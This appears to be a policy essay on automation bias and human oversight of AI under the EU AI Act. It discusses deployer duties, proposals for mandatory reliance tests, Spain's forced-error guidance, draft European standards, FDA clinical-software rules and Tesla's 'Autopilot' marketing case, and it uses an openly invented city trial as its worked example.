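The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to follow the instructions and give oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". A reviewer with two minutes for a ten-minute check arguably lacks that support.

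None of these articles applies yet. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those for hiring or benefits. They will apply to high-risk systems in regulated products, such as medical devices, from 2 August 2028. The EU delayed them partly because the technical standards were late.

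A system on the market before those dates is exempt until its design changes significantly. But if it is intended for public authorities, its provider and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design stays the same. The regulation gives that date in a paragraph about systems already on the market, so software that first goes on sale in January 2028 would have to comply at once. A table by the law firm Cooley could mislead a city on this point, because it gives 2030 as the new deadline for public-sector systems in general.

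Providers and deployers already have a related duty to take measures to support their staff's "AI literacy", but under the 2026 regulation they need not guarantee any particular level of it. A deployer could therefore run a course without checking whether reviewers catch more mistakes afterwards.

Providers of most stand-alone systems assess their own compliance, so no authority has to approve the product before it goes on sale. Authorities will mostly see evidence of over-reliance when they investigate a product already in use.

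### Whether a duty of awareness can work

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, argue that the Act gives only the provider a duty to address automation bias, although the deployer can also cause over-reliance. The provider controls the screen and the instructions, but workload, training and the choice of reviewers are up to the deployer, whose duties under Article 26 do not mention automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier think Article 26 can plausibly be read together with Article 14, which does mention it, to require deployers to act on the causes they control. A deployer could dispute that reading.

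They also see a considerable risk that providers will treat sending a notice as enough to meet the duty. They reject that interpretation because Article 14 requires effective oversight, and a notice that changes nothing does not make oversight effective.

Enforcement is harder still, because awareness is a state of mind. A regulator could treat over-reliance as evidence that awareness was lacking, but a single bad decision rarely proves over-reliance. In the city's trial, assuming that wrong advice never corrected a mistake, the aid caused only three in five of the errors that aided reviewers made on the claims it got wrong. They would have made the rest anyway. A claimant whose claim was wrongly refused could not tell whether the aid had caused the error.

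Laux and Ruschemeier expect that re-enacting a disputed decision process as an experiment would usually cost too much. That leaves expert testimony based on records, such as time stamps that show how long a reviewer spent on each case.

People may also disagree about the right answer. Laux and Ruschemeier discuss a hiring system whose provider promises that each group's selection rate will be at least 80 per cent of the highest group's rate. If four of ten men and three of ten women get interviews, the women's rate is 75 per cent of the men's, below the promised level. The employer may still judge the selection fair, and EU discrimination law has relied more on context than on statistical thresholds. With so few applicants, interviewing one more woman would make the rates equal.

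Some systems may be exempt from Article 14 because a provider can decide for itself that a system listed as high-risk poses no significant risk. It can do so, for example, if the system is not meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review. But if people over-rely on a tool meant only to support a decision, the tool can end up making it. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that providers who claim this exemption should first have to check their safeguards against automation bias.

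"Automation Bias in the AI Act" mainly proposes that the standards under the EU's AI Act should refer to the latest research on how people work with AI. That would keep the rules current and cover other biases, including the tendency to reject good advice. But the research on remedies is mixed, so two providers could cite it to support opposite designs.

Data protection law offers a route that does not depend on the 2027 date. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions based solely on automated processing. In a case about the German credit-scoring company SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice looked at whether the automated score had been decisive for the final decision, even though a person formally made it. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that a decision could still count as automated even when everyone has complied with the AI Act. A reliance test could therefore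 help a data protection authority, though the court set no acceptance rate above which a human decision counts as automated. The restriction also has exceptions, including for decisions that national law authorises with safeguards.

### Proposals to require tests of human oversight

Proof is much easier if the law requires a test before use. A regulator with results from testing a group of reviewers on seeded errors does not have to prove what any one reviewer knew, or why a particular claim went wrong.

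*Human Oversight Done Right* (Walter, 2023) proposed such a rule while the Act was still a draft. Every high-risk use would require a test of whether people can judge the quality of the system's advice and overrule it when necessary. The simplest test would compare outcomes under human oversight with those the system would have produced alone. If oversight did not prevent harm, the law should limit or prohibit that oversight. An article in The Parliament Magazine made a similar proposal to legislators before the Act passed, and specified randomised controlled trials. It argued, however, that if overseers cannot prevent a system's biases, nobody should deploy the system in its current form.

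In the invented city, the result of such a test would depend on the comparison and on how often the aid is wrong:

| Comparison | Reviewers with the aid | Alternative | Verdict on reviewers with the aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aid alone, wrong on 5% of claims | 1,010 errors per 10,000 | 500 | Worse |
| Aid alone, wrong on 20% of claims | 1,640 errors per 10,000 | 2,000 | Better |
| Reviewers alone, aid wrong on 5% | 1,010 errors per 10,000 | 2,000 | Better |

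If the law required a test without fixing these conditions, a provider could choose conditions that produced the result it wanted. The rule should also require the test to count correct outputs that reviewers reject, because Article 14 mentions only over-reliance, and a provider could satisfy it by making reviewers suspicious of everything.

The final Act did not adopt the proposal. Article 9 requires providers to test high-risk systems against measures they have set in advance, but does not expressly require them to test how well people oversee those systems.

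The main objections to mandatory tests concern cost, expertise and context. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares checklists with experiments. With a checklist, an auditor could confirm that overseers have been trained and told about over-reliance, and that the system has a stop button. This is cheap, but it may not show whether the overseers catch mistakes. An experiment can show that, but it needs people who know how to run one, and its results may not apply in another workplace. Nobody has settled how often to repeat it when the software or the staff change. Langer and colleagues also worry that uncertain rules will discourage small companies from using AI, while letting almost any arrangement pass as compliant.

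They suggest using a checklist and running an experiment when it gives no clear result. But a checklist can give a clear result that is wrong. The invented city could truthfully tick every item while its reviewers missed half of the aid's mistakes. It would be better to run a full test when a wrong decision would be serious. A small trial with seeded errors could screen the remaining systems.

Some of the other objections have partial answers. The city's test would take about 670 hours of staff time, which is a lot for one town but little for a provider that sells to 50 towns. An experimenter can test for unfair treatment by comparing selection rates instead of counting errors. Context is the hardest problem, because a provider cannot test the workload in an office that has not yet bought the product. A workable law might make the provider test the design and the deployer run a smaller check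 on site.

Laux and Ruschemeier call testing each oversight scheme a possible "gold standard", but expect legislators and standards bodies to be reluctant to require it for every high-risk system. The EU's data protection supervisor has accepted the premise behind the proposals. In its paper on human oversight (EDPS, 2025), it says many common assumptions about how people monitor automated decisions are overly optimistic, and recommends measures for both providers and deployers.

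### Spain's forced errors and the European standards

Official guidance from Spain's AI supervision agency (AESIA, 2025) recommends that providers build in a "forced error" mode, which deliberately seeds some errors in the outputs to see whether the people who will use the system notice them. Deployers would use it before launch and in training. In one of the guide's examples, which closely resembles the invented city's task, a system that recommends grants for families proposes an amount that does not fit a family's income and needs. The official has to notice, mark the output as wrong and enter the right amount.

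The guide restricts this mode to test environments, because a planted error in live use could become a real one. It sets no pass mark and includes neither a comparison group working without the system nor a count of correct outputs that officials reject. It also leaves the provider to build the function, so a deployer that wants an independent result should choose the errors itself.

The guide is not binding. A European standard could have more force, although companies do not have to follow one. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that harmonised standards translate legal requirements into technical specifications. Once the Commission has published a standard's reference in the EU's Official Journal, a provider that follows the standard is legally presumed to meet the requirements it covers.

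The first standard for the Act, EN 18286, reached that stage on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation. It covers quality management, or how a provider organises its work to meet the Act's requirements. CEN and CENELEC, the European standards bodies that wrote it, describe it as part of a broader set in *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026).

The standard that matters most for over-reliance, prEN 18229-3, is still a draft. Spain's guide refers to a planned standard that combined human oversight with logging and transparency, but oversight now has its own. The table of contents in *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), from Germany's standards institute, DIN, lists a clause on "Awareness of automation bias" and another, less than a page long, on "Testing for automation bias". The second heading is a promising sign that testing may become part of normal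 compliance, but the clause's value will depend on whom providers must test, which errors the tests must include, and what result is good enough.

DIN published the draft on 7 August 2026 and took public comments until 7 October, but those comments might not change the first edition. In 2025 the European standards bodies decided to speed up their work on AI. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that they can skip the formal vote after a positive public enquiry and deal with comments in the next version. If they do this for the oversight standard, a weak testing clause could take effect before anyone corrects it.

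### The US approach to clinical software

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, has considered automation bias in deciding which software to regulate. US law exempts some software that advises clinicians if the clinicians can independently review the basis for its recommendations and do not have to rely primarily on them.

The FDA's 2022 guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software*, explained that clinicians are more likely to over-rely on software when it gives one specific answer instead of a list of options, or when they have to act urgently. In the FDA's view, software that gives a single answer or supports urgent decisions would normally fall outside the exemption and count as a medical device.

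In January 2026 the FDA relaxed its guidance on software that gives a single recommendation. It does not intend to enforce device requirements against such software where only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions for exemption. Developers therefore don't have to add poor options just to make a list. But clinicians still have to notice when the software recommends the wrong option, and a single wrong answer may be as persuasive as before.

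A regulator can check how many options a screen shows much more easily than whether its users are aware of a bias, so the FDA's approach is more practical than Article 14 in that respect. Its weakness is that it assumes clinicians will review the basis for a recommendation if they can. The students in Skitka's experiment had gauges that they knew were always right, but still followed most of the monitor's wrong directives.

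### Two summaries of one experiment

Even an accurate summary can give officials the wrong idea of a result. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre has described its experiment on hiring and lending in two ways. In 2024 EU Policy Lab, which is part of the Centre, wrote that overseers "largely ignored AI advice" in line with their own discriminatory preferences. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) reported that overseers were "just as likely to follow advice" from an AI whether or not its makers had programmed it to be fair.

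The two statements are compatible. The first describes how much the professionals followed the AI, which was very little. The second compares the fair AI with the biased one, and the experiment found no significant difference. But the 2025 wording, "just as likely", doesn't show how often they followed either one. It would be accurate whether reviewers followed both in 10 per cent of cases or in 80 per cent. If the biased AI favoured one group by 20 percentage points, reviewers with no bias of their own would produce a gap of 2 points at the lower rate and 16 at the higher.

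An official who read only the first summary might worry mainly about the professionals' own prejudices and expect little benefit from making the AI fairer, while one who read only the second might picture people obediently passing on a machine's bias and conclude that regulating the machine is the priority. The 2025 article's warning that human oversight may perpetuate discrimination encourages the second reading, although the article also discusses human biases and calls for measures to address both human and machine bias.

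A better sentence would give both the level of reliance and the comparison: "Professionals rarely followed either AI, and we found no sign that they followed the fair one more than the biased one." Leaving out the level could matter because the 2025 article is meant to inform standards and guidelines under the AI Act. A committee that wants to reduce over-reliance needs to know that this experiment found very little reliance of any kind.

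### "Autopilot" and the evidence on names

Driver-assistance systems steer and control speed, but the driver has to keep watching the road. In 2019 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an insurer-funded US research body, published a survey of more than 2,000 drivers about the names of five such systems. When asked about "Autopilot", the name of Tesla's system, 48 per cent thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel. For each of the other names, the figure was 33 per cent or less.

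The survey measured what people believed, not how they drove. The Institute did not tell respondents which company made each system, but many had probably heard of Autopilot, so its reputation may explain part of the difference. Owners who had used the system might also have answered differently.

An experiment by the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, a research charity linked to the American Automobile Association, came closer to testing cause and effect. Participants learned about the same system under one of two invented names. The information given with the name "AutonoDrive" stressed the system's abilities, while the information given with "DriveAssist" stressed its limits. In the AutonoDrive group, 42 per cent said the name made it sound as if the car could drive itself, compared with 4 per cent in the DriveAssist group. The AutonoDrive group was also more likely to believe that the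 system would act in situations it could not handle. Because the name and the information changed together, the experiment cannot show how much of this difference in belief came from the name. Testing each name with both kinds of information could have separated the two effects.

In 2022, California's Department of Motor Vehicles accused Tesla of misleading advertising over "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability". In December 2025, the department adopted an administrative judge's finding against Tesla and gave the company time to change its marketing before suspending its licence to sell cars. In February 2026, the department announced that Tesla had stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing and would avoid the suspension.

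The department cited neither study in its original accusation. It quoted Tesla's advertising and argued that the words described a car that could drive itself, which Tesla's cars could not do. Officials may have known about the research, which supports their concern, but the accusation did not depend on it.

The case shows that a regulator may need much less evidence to restrict a claim than to restrict a product. The department had to show that the advertising was misleading, not that the name caused crashes. Someone who wants a regulator to change how a system monitors drivers would need evidence of how drivers behave, such as how long they look away from the road under different designs.

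### How to reach officials

The best route depends on who can still change the decision. Under the 2026 regulation, the guidelines that the European Commission must write on high-risk systems must also cover deployers' duties under Article 26. The Commission must pay particular attention to the needs of local public authorities, so the invented city would have good reason to respond to any consultation on the guidelines. It could explain what a reliance test costs a town and which parts of the test the provider should do.

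To influence a standard, an experimenter usually goes through a national body. BSI, the UK's standards body, lets people read and comment on the oversight draft online. Its page, *BS EN 18229-3 AI trustworthiness framework*, at one point listed only four comments, so a good submission may stand out. Joining a committee takes more time but lets a researcher influence the text before the public sees it. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) reports that experts from the consumer organisation ANEC contributed to EN 18286 from the beginning. Access is still a concern, and the European Ombudsman has questioned the Commission about how transparent and inclusive the process is.

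A committee can use replacement wording more easily than a general complaint. Based on its trial, the invented city might propose this text for the clause on testing:

> The provider shall test the system with people representative of its intended overseers, using outputs known to be right or wrong. The report shall state how often these people accept wrong outputs and reject right ones, and how often people without the system make errors on the same cases.

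A legislator needs something shorter, such as the half-page statement the city wrote for its own decision makers. It should open with the requested change to the law. Spoken testimony should use the same figures, and the witness should prepare for the likely question about them. In the city's case, that question is why reviewers should stay if the aid alone makes fewer errors.

In court, an expert's background may matter as much as the result. Laux and Ruschemeier report that when the science is very uncertain, the EU's Court of Justice has considered experts' credentials, their fields and whether they work for public or private institutions. Researchers should therefore disclose who paid for the trial, whether the supplier provided the product or could comment on the results before publication, and any income that depends on the outcome. A law requiring reliance tests would benefit companies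 that sell them, while software suppliers have an interest in avoiding such a law.

Whoever submits the evidence should also explain its limits. The city's results are a good reason to require tests of similar benefits software, but they do not justify applying the city's 30 per cent limit to hospitals, where reviewers have different skills and a missed mistake can kill someone.
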